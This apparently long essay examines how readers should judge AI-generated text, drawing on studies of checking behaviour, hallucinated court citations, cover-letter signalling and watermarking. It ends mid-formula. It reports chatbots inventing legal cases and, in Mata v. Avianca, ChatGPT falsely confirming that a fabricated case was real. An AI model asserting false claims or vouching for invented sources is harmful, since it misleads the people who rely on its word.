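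Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees with much of this but objects that a thing that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Pebbles on a beach that happen to form the word "hi", for example, are not greeting anyone. Fisher therefore drops attitudes from the definition of bullshit. A model is "mindlessly bullshitting" when it responds to a factual question with a claim that it has not assessed for truth.

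On that definition a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, and got a detailed account of a 1992 garden party, complete with photographers. A month later the same question produced a reply that there was no record of any such incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, though she couldn't be sure, since better training might have had the same effect. She also thinks that systems that look up facts in outside sources or pass calculations to other software avoid bullshitting when they work.

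Fisher's definition is clearer, but it is a poor guide to what a reader should believe. She allows that the sources may be bad and the answer false, as long as the model takes some account of truth. A chatbot that checked Ardley's reliability on Ardley's own website would meet her definition, but Joan would be hardly better off.

The older argument that models are designed only to produce convincing text is also out of date, because developers now reward models for right answers in the second stage of training. Kalai and colleagues' complaint that the scoring also rewards guesses is narrower and easier to act on.

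### What survives better models?

TsviBT's essay describes AI-generated text as having no mind behind it that can run experiments or correct itself. TsviBT limited this claim to 2025, but commenters disputed it even for that year. One pointed out that GPT-5 already wrote code, looked things up and fixed its own errors on hard scientific tasks, and lacked only the ability to learn from the exchange afterwards. TsviBT answered that only investigation that produces new and interesting concepts counts.

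Models have since come much closer to that high bar. A model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, the mathematicians Tom Hales and Timothy Gowers regard an AI as the legitimate author of the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Silicon Reckoner replies that reason alone can't settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social convention. Whoever counts as the author, it has become hard to maintain that generated text never has any investigation behind it.

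A model can also acquire a track record, and faster than a person can. Suppose the firm gave a chatbot 200 past supplier decisions, without revealing how they turned out, and it got 95% right. Its true accuracy on such decisions would probably be within about three percentage points of that. No buyer would sit through such a test. The result would hold only for that model on that sort of question, so the firm would have to repeat the test when the provider replaced the model. The director could use the result to judge how far to trust the recommendation, but he would still have no one to hold to account if the cupboards turned out to be faulty.

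Follow-up questions are a harder case. The director can already paste the memo into a chatbot and ask about it. If he asks whether the certificate is current, a model with web access can look it up, and its answer will be as reliable as its source. If he asks why the memo preferred Ardley, he will get a fluent reason that may have nothing to do with how the recommendation was made. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement about itself is evidence only if the statement refers to what it seems to describe and was partly caused by it.

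Her own example is a model's familiar denial that it is conscious. The wording is almost absent from the huge amount of text that models learn from first, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers use later. The denial therefore reflects what the developers trained the model to produce, and it would probably appear whether or not it was true. People also invent reasons for their choices, so Joan's account of her own thinking can be doubted too.

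None of these advances would make the chatbot's memo Joan's own. Near the end of the essay, TsviBT argues that even if models turn out to be genuine minds, generated text "is not your testimony". This is the part of the argument that doesn't depend on a theory of minds. One commenter noted that nearly the same objection applies to a human ghostwriter, and that it seldom came up before because ghostwriters cost so much more. LessWrong, the forum that carried the essay, later drew on it for a rule about labelling generated posts.

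If the chatbot became better than Joan at choosing hinges, the director might prefer its memo to hers. But if he took its memo as her word, he would still be wrong about what Joan knows and how many independent opinions he had. To vouch for the memo, Joan has to check it and tell him what she checked, but she doesn't have to retype it. "I confirmed the certificate with the issuing body on Tuesday" is her testimony if she did so and means him to rely on it, even if the chatbot suggested the phrasing.

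## Do readers check what generated text tells them?

Google Search is the easiest place to observe whether readers check generated text. Since 2024, Google has put a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above the results for many searches. The summary links to web pages that are supposed to support it, so a reader who doubts a claim can check it by clicking a link.

Very few do. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center recruited 900 US adults, chosen to be as representative as possible, and recorded their web browsing throughout March 2025. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. When a summary appeared, they clicked a link to one of its sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary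 and 15% without one, and they were more likely to stop browsing altogether when there was a summary (26% compared with 16%).

The 1% may be a little low, because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources. They also couldn't tell whether the summaries made people less likely to click. Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, and people who ask a question may be content with a short answer wherever it appears.

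Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether AI Overviews change how often people click outside links. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews before they could see them, and for another 396 it left Google unchanged. When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 outside links on average, and people who couldn't clicked 0.61. These searches led to no outside click 72% of the time with the summary, against 54% without it. Over 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure, and the people without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

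In a later account, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches that showed a summary, people opened about three cited sources per hundred such searches.

The other 97 readers weren't necessarily careless. Checking is worthwhile only when the effort is smaller than the chance of an error times the loss it would cause, and someone who wants to know when the Oscars start loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong. Neither study reports whether people clicked more when the question was serious, which we would most like to know.

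People click more in other settings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's archive in late 2024. A randomly chosen 10,922 of them saw an AI answer, citing up to five of the paper's articles, above the usual results. The share of searches followed by a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher in this group than among the other readers, while the share followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 points lower. Readers shown AI answers also searched more often and opened 6% more articles each. Visitors to a newspaper's website presumably came to read articles, so many of these clicks may have been for more detail, and Lee and colleagues can't distinguish them from clicks made to verify the answer.

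Survey respondents report more checking. According to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news sources behind it, against 19% for search engines. Most of that gap exists because only about 10% of people get news from chatbots in any week. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette. Of the chatbot users who click, 44% say they do it to verify facts, according to The Decoder. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the survey's researchers, warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. But chatbot news readers are also unusually interested in news, which may explain part of the gap between 42% and 1%.

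A reader can also question the chatbot itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply. In 368,644 of them the answer contained something checkable, and in 28.7% of these the user asked for evidence, asked whether the answer was right, or disputed it. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it classified as sceptical.

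A small share of conversations contained much of the doubt. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group, compared with 5% of those about writing, probably because broken code is easier to notice than a flat paragraph. Users who checked elsewhere and said nothing would count as accepting the answer, so 28.7% may understate how much people check. But asking a chatbot "are you sure?" hardly counts as checking, because the same program answers.

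The answers often gave users little to check them against. Biswas and Lin found phrases that appeal to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, and a web address in only 1.33%. Their method of finding the phrases was rough, and about a third of the matches in a small sample were mistakes. The published records may also have lost some links. After correcting for the mistaken matches, appeals to authority were still about sixteen times as common as web addresses.

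### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Logs like these can't show whether a reader was right to accept an answer. To study that, researchers plant errors so that they know which answers are wrong. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each in August 2024. They picked questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time, though participants weren't told this. Each answer came either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

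| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's scores on the right and wrong answers. With no explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the questions had surprising answers. Adding an explanation made them more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them more likely to agree with a right answer and ten points less likely to agree with a wrong one.

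These results depend heavily on Theta being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right nine times out of ten, they would get 72% of the questions right with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone, and 74% with both. Explanations would then beat sources because people would have many more right answers to accept. But 83% of readers would believe the one answer in ten that was wrong.

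Sources help less than they might because most people don't open them, even in an experiment about getting answers right. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who ignored the links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

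Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, and with the other wrong answers 83% of the time. The contradictions made some readers more careful, but most still accepted an answer they could have refuted with the figures in front of them. Because there were only three such explanations, part of the difference could come from the questions.

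In 2023, before most of this work, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. This would explain why a link helps when a paragraph of reasons doesn't. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea the same year, using mazes. If an AI says that a large maze leads to exit B, checking this yourself is tedious. If it also draws the route, you can follow the line and see whether it passes through a wall. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier in this way, and had little effect when the maze was easy to solve anyway.

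On this view, a copy of Ardley's certificate is a good explanation, while a paragraph on why Ardley is reliable is a poor one, since Joan would have to check the paragraph as well. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of help in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the experiment in which generated explanations made people overlook errors. They gave 162 people in the United States fifteen answers each that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could open the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

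| Help provided | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Generated explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the averages that Irons and colleagues published. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught equals (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, accuracy was 80.8% and acceptance was 86.5%, which gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%.

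Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, from 81% to 86%, and the difference could have been due to chance. The people with explanations did almost as well as the others because they accepted nearly every right answer, but they missed most of the wrong ones and were no less confident in their judgements. The people with three paragraphs rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain what they needed.

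The comparison is a little unfair to explanations because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations usually supported whatever answer it was given. The researchers suggest that asking a model for the case for and against might mislead people less, though earlier work indicates that some over-reliance would remain. The kind of help made no difference to accuracy when the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place. Explanations lowered accuracy on lists and summaries, and most of Joan's memo is summary.

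*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that came closer to ordinary work. Participants completed three timed tasks (a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan) with the task on one half of the screen and a chatbot and a search engine on the other. The researchers inserted plausible falsehoods into the chatbot's replies, then looked for them in what people handed in. Habits associated with using the falsehoods included heavy copying and pasting, skimping on the task material and returning to the chatbot repeatedly. An employer could observe the same habits without knowing which answers were false.

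### Hedges and warnings

If readers won't check everything, a chatbot could flag the answers that most need checking. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered people's trust in a system and made their own answers more accurate. Hedges also lower trust in correct answers, so they help only if they appear more often on wrong ones. Readers would soon learn to ignore hedges that appeared in every sentence.

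In real conversations, hedging makes little visible difference to how users respond. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support rather than accept it, and about 4% more likely to dispute it rather than accept it. The effect was larger and more useful in technical help, where hedged answers drew more questions and fewer flat objections.

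General warnings have even less effect. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed eighteen studies of how people handle AI errors during tasks. In one, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice as much as students who didn't. In another, people who read short descriptions of where an AI tended to go wrong caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

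The difference makes sense if readers have limited attention. "This memo may contain errors" applies equally to the price, the delivery time and the certificate, so Joan doesn't learn which to check. If the warning is "Chatbots often guess about small firms' reputations", she knows to check the sentence on reliability. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there are few studies of specific warnings so far, and that most researchers measure only whether people relied on an answer and infer from this whether they doubted or checked it. A notice that a text is AI-generated may work differently from either kind of warning.

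### How often are the answers wrong?

How much it matters whether readers check depends on how often the text is wrong. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, search summaries written by a version of Google's Gemini model. They used another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the pages the summary cited. Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98.

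The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. They didn't mention another 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The summaries contained 13 claims on average, so there was about one contradicted claim for every three summaries.

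A claim without support may still be true. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media pages or the text behind paywalls, so some of the missing support may be there. More than half of their searches were about sport and only 278 were about health, so the overall figure is a poor guide to medical answers. They also cite an earlier evaluation, from 2025, in which between 50% and 90% of statements by several models with web access lacked full support from their sources. That study used different models and a different test, so the gap doesn't show that models improved over the year.

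Xu and colleagues also found that the pages AI Overviews cite come from more credible sites, on average, than the ordinary search results beside them. But a source's credibility was almost unrelated to whether it supported the claim. A respected newspaper's name next to a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper reported it, and a reader who reads only the name has checked very little.

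These rates give a rough cost of trusting a claim without checking it. Suppose 3% of an assistant's claims are wrong and Joan would lose $300 by acting on a wrong one. Trusting a claim costs her $9 on average, so a $10 check isn't worth it. If she would lose $1,000, trusting it costs $30 on average and she should check. If her decision depends on four claims all being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 11%. With $300 at stake, trusting all four then costs her about $34 on average.

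Readers can also do worse with an assistant's help than the assistant does alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong with a patient, and what to do next, in ten medical scenarios. The models identified the conditions more often when researchers tested them alone than the people did with the models' help. Those people did no better than others who used their usual sources. So we can't predict from an assistant's test score how well its readers will do, because some of the errors come from the conversation.

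### Mistakes that came to light

The best-known examples of unchecked generated text are in court documents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm in 2023 for citing judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. A search of any legal database would have shown within a minute that the case did not exist.

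Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and similar AI-generated material, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for such filings, treating the false citations as a failure to verify and making no allowance for the use of software. A judge takes the citations in a brief as the lawyer's testimony, just as the director takes the memo as Joan's.

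In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that don't exist. It also included a quotation from a court judgment that does not appear in the judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said that the recommendations stood. They may well have been sound, but the department had also paid for the evidence behind them, and some of that evidence was fictitious.

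When a reader doesn't check generated text, someone else sometimes has to pay for the error. Jake Moffatt, a Canadian passenger, relied on incorrect information about fares from Air Canada's chatbot. He could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Like Joan with her thirty branch managers, Air Canada could have checked the information once for everyone.

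We can't use such cases to measure how often people trust generated text too much. Charlotin's database leaves out lawyers who asked a chatbot for precedents and looked up every one, as well as lawyers who checked nothing and were lucky. Without knowing how many filings drew on a chatbot, we can't turn 500 failures into a rate, and a rising count could mean more careless lawyers, more lawyers using chatbots or more suspicious judges.

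The cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to catch. An invented citation is easy to prove, and the opposing side in court has every reason to look it up. If a generated brief cites a real case but slightly misstates the ruling, the error is much harder to catch, and few people are paid to look for a wrong sentence in an ordinary office memo. Estimating how often lawyers file such errors would require drawing filings at random, including those nobody had complained about, and checking every citation.

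## What happens when good writing no longer shows effort?

A manager who reads Joan's memo at her annual review can learn something about her from it only if a worse buyer would have found it harder to write. The economist Spence (1973) built a theory of hiring on this idea in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can't tell in advance how good an applicant will be, so he looks at traits such as age, which applicants can't change, and education, which they can. Spence called the changeable traits signals. He argued that a signal can separate good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones can acquire it more easily, because otherwise everyone would acquire it equally.

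Suppose the furniture firm advertises for a freelance web developer. An able developer's work is worth $200 to the firm and a less able one's is worth $100, but the firm can't tell them apart. It can see that some applicants send a letter tailored to the job, which mentions the firm's catalogue and the fault in its order form. An able developer understands the job at once and writes such a letter in $60 worth of time, while a less able one would need $120 worth.

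The firm offers $200 to anyone who sends a tailored letter and $100 to anyone else. The able developer ends up with $200 − $60 = $140 if she writes one and $100 if she doesn't, so she writes one. The less able developer would end up with $80 if he wrote one and $100 if he didn't, so he doesn't. The firm expected tailored letters to come from able developers, and they do, so it has no reason to change its offer. Spence's example has the same proportions, with education in place of the letter.

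If both developers have a chatbot that writes the letter for a few cents, everyone sends one. A firm that still paid $200 for each developer would lose $100 on every less able one it hired, so it has to offer everyone the average instead. If half the applicants are able, the average is $150, and even the able developers are better off than before, because they no longer spend $60 proving themselves. If only one in five is able, the average is $120, and each able developer loses $20. With these numbers, losing the signal hurts the able developers only if they make up less than 40% of applicants. Spence similarly argued that signalling through education can leave everyone worse off than if nobody did it.

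The model makes the chatbot look better than it should in one respect, because the firm in the model breaks even whichever developer it hires. A real firm with a difficult job may need the able developer, and then it has lost information that would have changed its decision.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one engaged with the job post. Click records showed that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers took an average of about a minute and a half between opening a post and applying.

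Before ChatGPT, employers could learn something about a freelancer even from the small effort of writing a good application letter. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. The higher scorers had usually spent longer on the application, and they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement had only the effect of a $15 price cut, and among the freelancers who got jobs, a better letter no longer predicted a better rating. The time spent on the application still predicted the rating, but employers can't see how long a freelancer spent. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

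Employers had more to read, too. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after it.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to charge more, and without letters to justify the price, they lose jobs to cheaper rivals. Reputation, country and the other things employers could see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average pay fell by 5%, while employers came out very slightly ahead because the savings outweighed the drop in quality. Real employers still gave letters some weight in 2024, so the actual losses then were probably smaller.

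The website's AI tool, introduced without warning in April 2023, allowed a more direct test. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared freelancers with and without access over eight months, using more than five million applications. Access made letters more tailored, with the largest gains among freelancers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who still wrote every letter themselves lost much of the benefit of tailoring.

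Employers turned to the website's reputation scores, which summarise past work there. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%, which favours established freelancers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, pay or the share of jobs completed. If less able workers were winning many more jobs, we might expect a smaller share to be completed, so the steady completion rate is some evidence against the more pessimistic simulation. But the study covered only the first five months after the tool's launch, and the researchers caution that the long-term effect may differ.

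Most freelancers submitted the AI's draft almost unchanged, but a given freelancer was still more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing. One standard deviation more editing time went with an increase in the chance of an offer equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate. Freelancers may have edited most carefully when the job suited them best, which would explain part of the increase.

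### Scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers have also used prose as a clue to the quality of the work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from 2018 to mid-2024. The study looked for abstracts whose choice of words resembled a language model's, and counted an author as an adopter from the first such paper. Adopters then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar non-adopters, depending on the archive.

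The study measured writing complexity with the Flesch formula, which is based on the length of sentences and words. Among papers with no sign of language-model use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers that showed signs of it, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published there. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

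We would expect this if complex prose used to require a command of the subject and no longer does. But Kusumegi and colleagues can't show that the models caused it, because authors chose whether to use them. Their method also tends to miss authors who edited the model's text heavily, so careless papers are probably overrepresented among those it identifies. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

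Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, studied submissions through February 2026 to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help edit. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. The researchers ran a commercial AI-text detector on every abstract and compared its scores with the editors' decisions.

| Detector's AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
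|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI seems to have done no harm, but submissions with the most heavily generated abstracts were invited for revision about a quarter as often as those with little or no AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were reacting to weak research and probably hadn't recognised the AI's style. If some editors did recognise it and disliked it, the rejections would be a poorer guide to quality. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, heavier use of AI no longer had a significant effect on the decision, so heavy use may mostly be a sign of authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway.

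Both teams used the Flesch readability formula, but Kusumegi and colleagues treat a hard-to-read abstract as sophisticated, while Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as badly written. Either way, a reviewer in 2026 who is impressed by long sentences and long words is probably making a mistake.

Kostakos (2026) proposes in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly disregard the prose. This follows from Spence's argument, since a feature that everyone can produce with equally little effort doesn't distinguish one author from another. But bad prose was a quick reason to reject a paper, whereas judging its methods takes hours, and there are now more papers to judge. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that overworked editors will rely on the author's name and university instead, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores.

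### What polished prose suggests about its writer

Readers infer much more than competence from a piece of writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

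About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs, with no mention of AI. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made the same writers seem 23 points more informative, 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers also seemed richer and better educated, and the odds that a reader took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. Confidence ratings rose by 18 points for the writers who had sounded least confident in their own words, but by less than 3 for those who had already sounded confident.

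These impressions affected what readers did. In a later experiment, each reader had 20 pence and could send some of it to a paragraph's writer. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the writer could return part of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. They sent only about half a penny more where AI had barely changed how the writer came across, and 2.5 pence more where it had changed this a lot. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions further, again mainly where AI had changed the writer's image most.

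Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but measure only how readers' impressions of the two versions differ. Some of the new impressions may be more accurate. An engineer whose hesitant English made her seem uneducated might get a fairer reading with AI's help.

The added extremity is harder to defend, because the writers themselves disliked the idea. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. In another experiment, the researchers generated several versions and chose the one they predicted would exaggerate least. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The blander versions also lost some of the clarity and confidence the writers had liked.

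### Suspicion without labels

The readers in those experiments had no particular reason to suspect AI, but a shopper on Amazon might. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) found suspicion of AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and about 3% for all other books combined. Gardening had the highest share outside generative AI, at 5.7%.

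Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for a shallow or formulaic book. Others gave specific evidence, such as a chatbot's replies left in the text or an author who didn't appear to exist. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book reported such evidence independently, which is much more convincing. Star ratings can hide these suspicions. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia doesn't know which books a model wrote, so we can't tell how often the reviewers were right. We also can't tell from the most visible critical reviews how many ordinary readers are suspicious.

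In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues described a related pattern, which they called the Replicant Effect. As Dibia summarises it, readers penalise text they think is AI-written when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and machine texts. This makes sense if suspicion works by comparison. Readers who thought every text was generated would have no reason to mark one down for it, but when they expect a mix, they try to pick out the generated ones.

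Readers usually can't tell whether an AI wrote a text. Dibia cites six experiments in which people were right only 50% to 52% of the time, although people who use language models daily for writing can do far better. If half of a hundred memos are AI-generated and a reader who does no better than chance picks out fifty as AI-written, about twenty-five of those fifty will have been written entirely by people. Writers who did use AI have little reason to say so, because readers tend to trust a text less once its writer admits it, so the people who wrote their own memos remain under suspicion.

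### Was the old signal fair?

Losing the signal can also help, because a signal can be unfair. Suppose an excellent developer who writes English slowly applies to the furniture firm. A tailored letter would cost her $120, as much as it costs a less able developer who is fluent. She doesn't send one, so the firm takes her for a $100 developer. The letter would have shown how good her English was, but the firm wanted to know how well she codes. She can avoid being misjudged this way by using a chatbot.

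Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI's effect on evaluators' accuracy depends on whether it helps experts or novices more. If evaluators score applications out of ten, then among native speakers an expert might score 7 and a novice 4 without AI, and 8 and 7 with it. The gap shrinks, so evaluators make more mistakes. Among people with weaker English, the expert might go from 4 to 7 and the novice only from 3 to 4, because it takes some knowledge of the field to guide the chatbot and spot its errors. The gap then grows, and evaluators make fewer mistakes.

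Those scores are invented, but an experiment in 2023 found the same pattern. Its 343 participants wrote job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't, first alone and then with the option to use ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience in hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be a real expert. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9% overall, but their judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries became more accurate. The evaluators knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help, so they may have been better able to adjust for it than real employers, who usually don't know.

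The evidence from science is less encouraging. In the preprint study, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89% after adopting a language model, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that writing in English had been holding many of them back, but publishing more papers doesn't necessarily mean that each is judged more fairly. At *Organization Science*, editors were about 32 percentage points more likely to reject a paper without review if all its authors worked in non-English-speaking countries, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Better English would hardly have helped if the editors were objecting to topics or methods. Among papers that reached reviewers, heavier use of AI no longer seemed to count against teams from these countries, though they still had more rejections overall.

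On Freelancer.com, too, the old signal was fairer than it looks. Galdin and Silbert found that employers had paid for evidence that a freelancer had read and understood the job, but had paid no detectable premium for the more general qualities the researchers scored, which included correct English and a professional tone. When employers lost this signal, they lost a reasonable guide to who would do the work well, and the reputation scores they turned to instead are no better for a talented newcomer from abroad.

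AI help seems to make judgement fairer when the writing mainly reflected the writer's English, and less accurate when it reflected the writer's care or understanding. Evaluators in the ChatGPT experiment responded sensibly, by wanting 6% to 9% more of the costlier evidence, such as a background check. Joan's manager could use a simpler test and ask her why the second-cheapest supplier lost. If she did the comparison herself, she can answer in a minute, but if she forwarded the memo unread, she would have to do the work first.

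## Can anyone establish where a text came from?

Joan's manager can ask her why the second-cheapest supplier lost, but a reader who has only the memo must look for evidence of its origin in the words or the file. That evidence may be accidental, such as phrases a chatbot uses often, or deliberate, such as a watermark, which the company that runs the model builds into the way the model picks words.

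*Keyrings and TextOrca*, in which the French AI company Mistral described its own watermark in December 2026, introduces the idea with a coin. If you generate heads and tails with a formula that starts from a secret number, the results look like fair tosses to everyone else, but you can run the formula again and compare. A real coin would match twelve of the formula's results in a row only about once in 4,096 attempts. Language models similarly use random numbers to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". A developer can compute those numbers from a secret key and the last few words, then later check whether a text fits them.

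### Green words and red words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one of the first such methods and still the easiest to follow. Before the model picks a token, the software uses a formula to turn the preceding token into a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model more likely to pick green tokens. The lists change whenever the preceding token does.

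In the strict version, the model may pick only green tokens. This is easy to detect but ruins some sentences, since "Obama" may be on the red list that follows "Barack". The gentler version adds a bonus to the score of every green token before the program turns scores into probabilities. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability and only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 88%. If "Obama" has a 99.9% probability and is red, its probability stays above 99%.

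The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in the text. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will pick green tokens only by chance, at a rate written γ (gamma), which is one half if the lists are equally long. For a text of T tokens, the detector computes

z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

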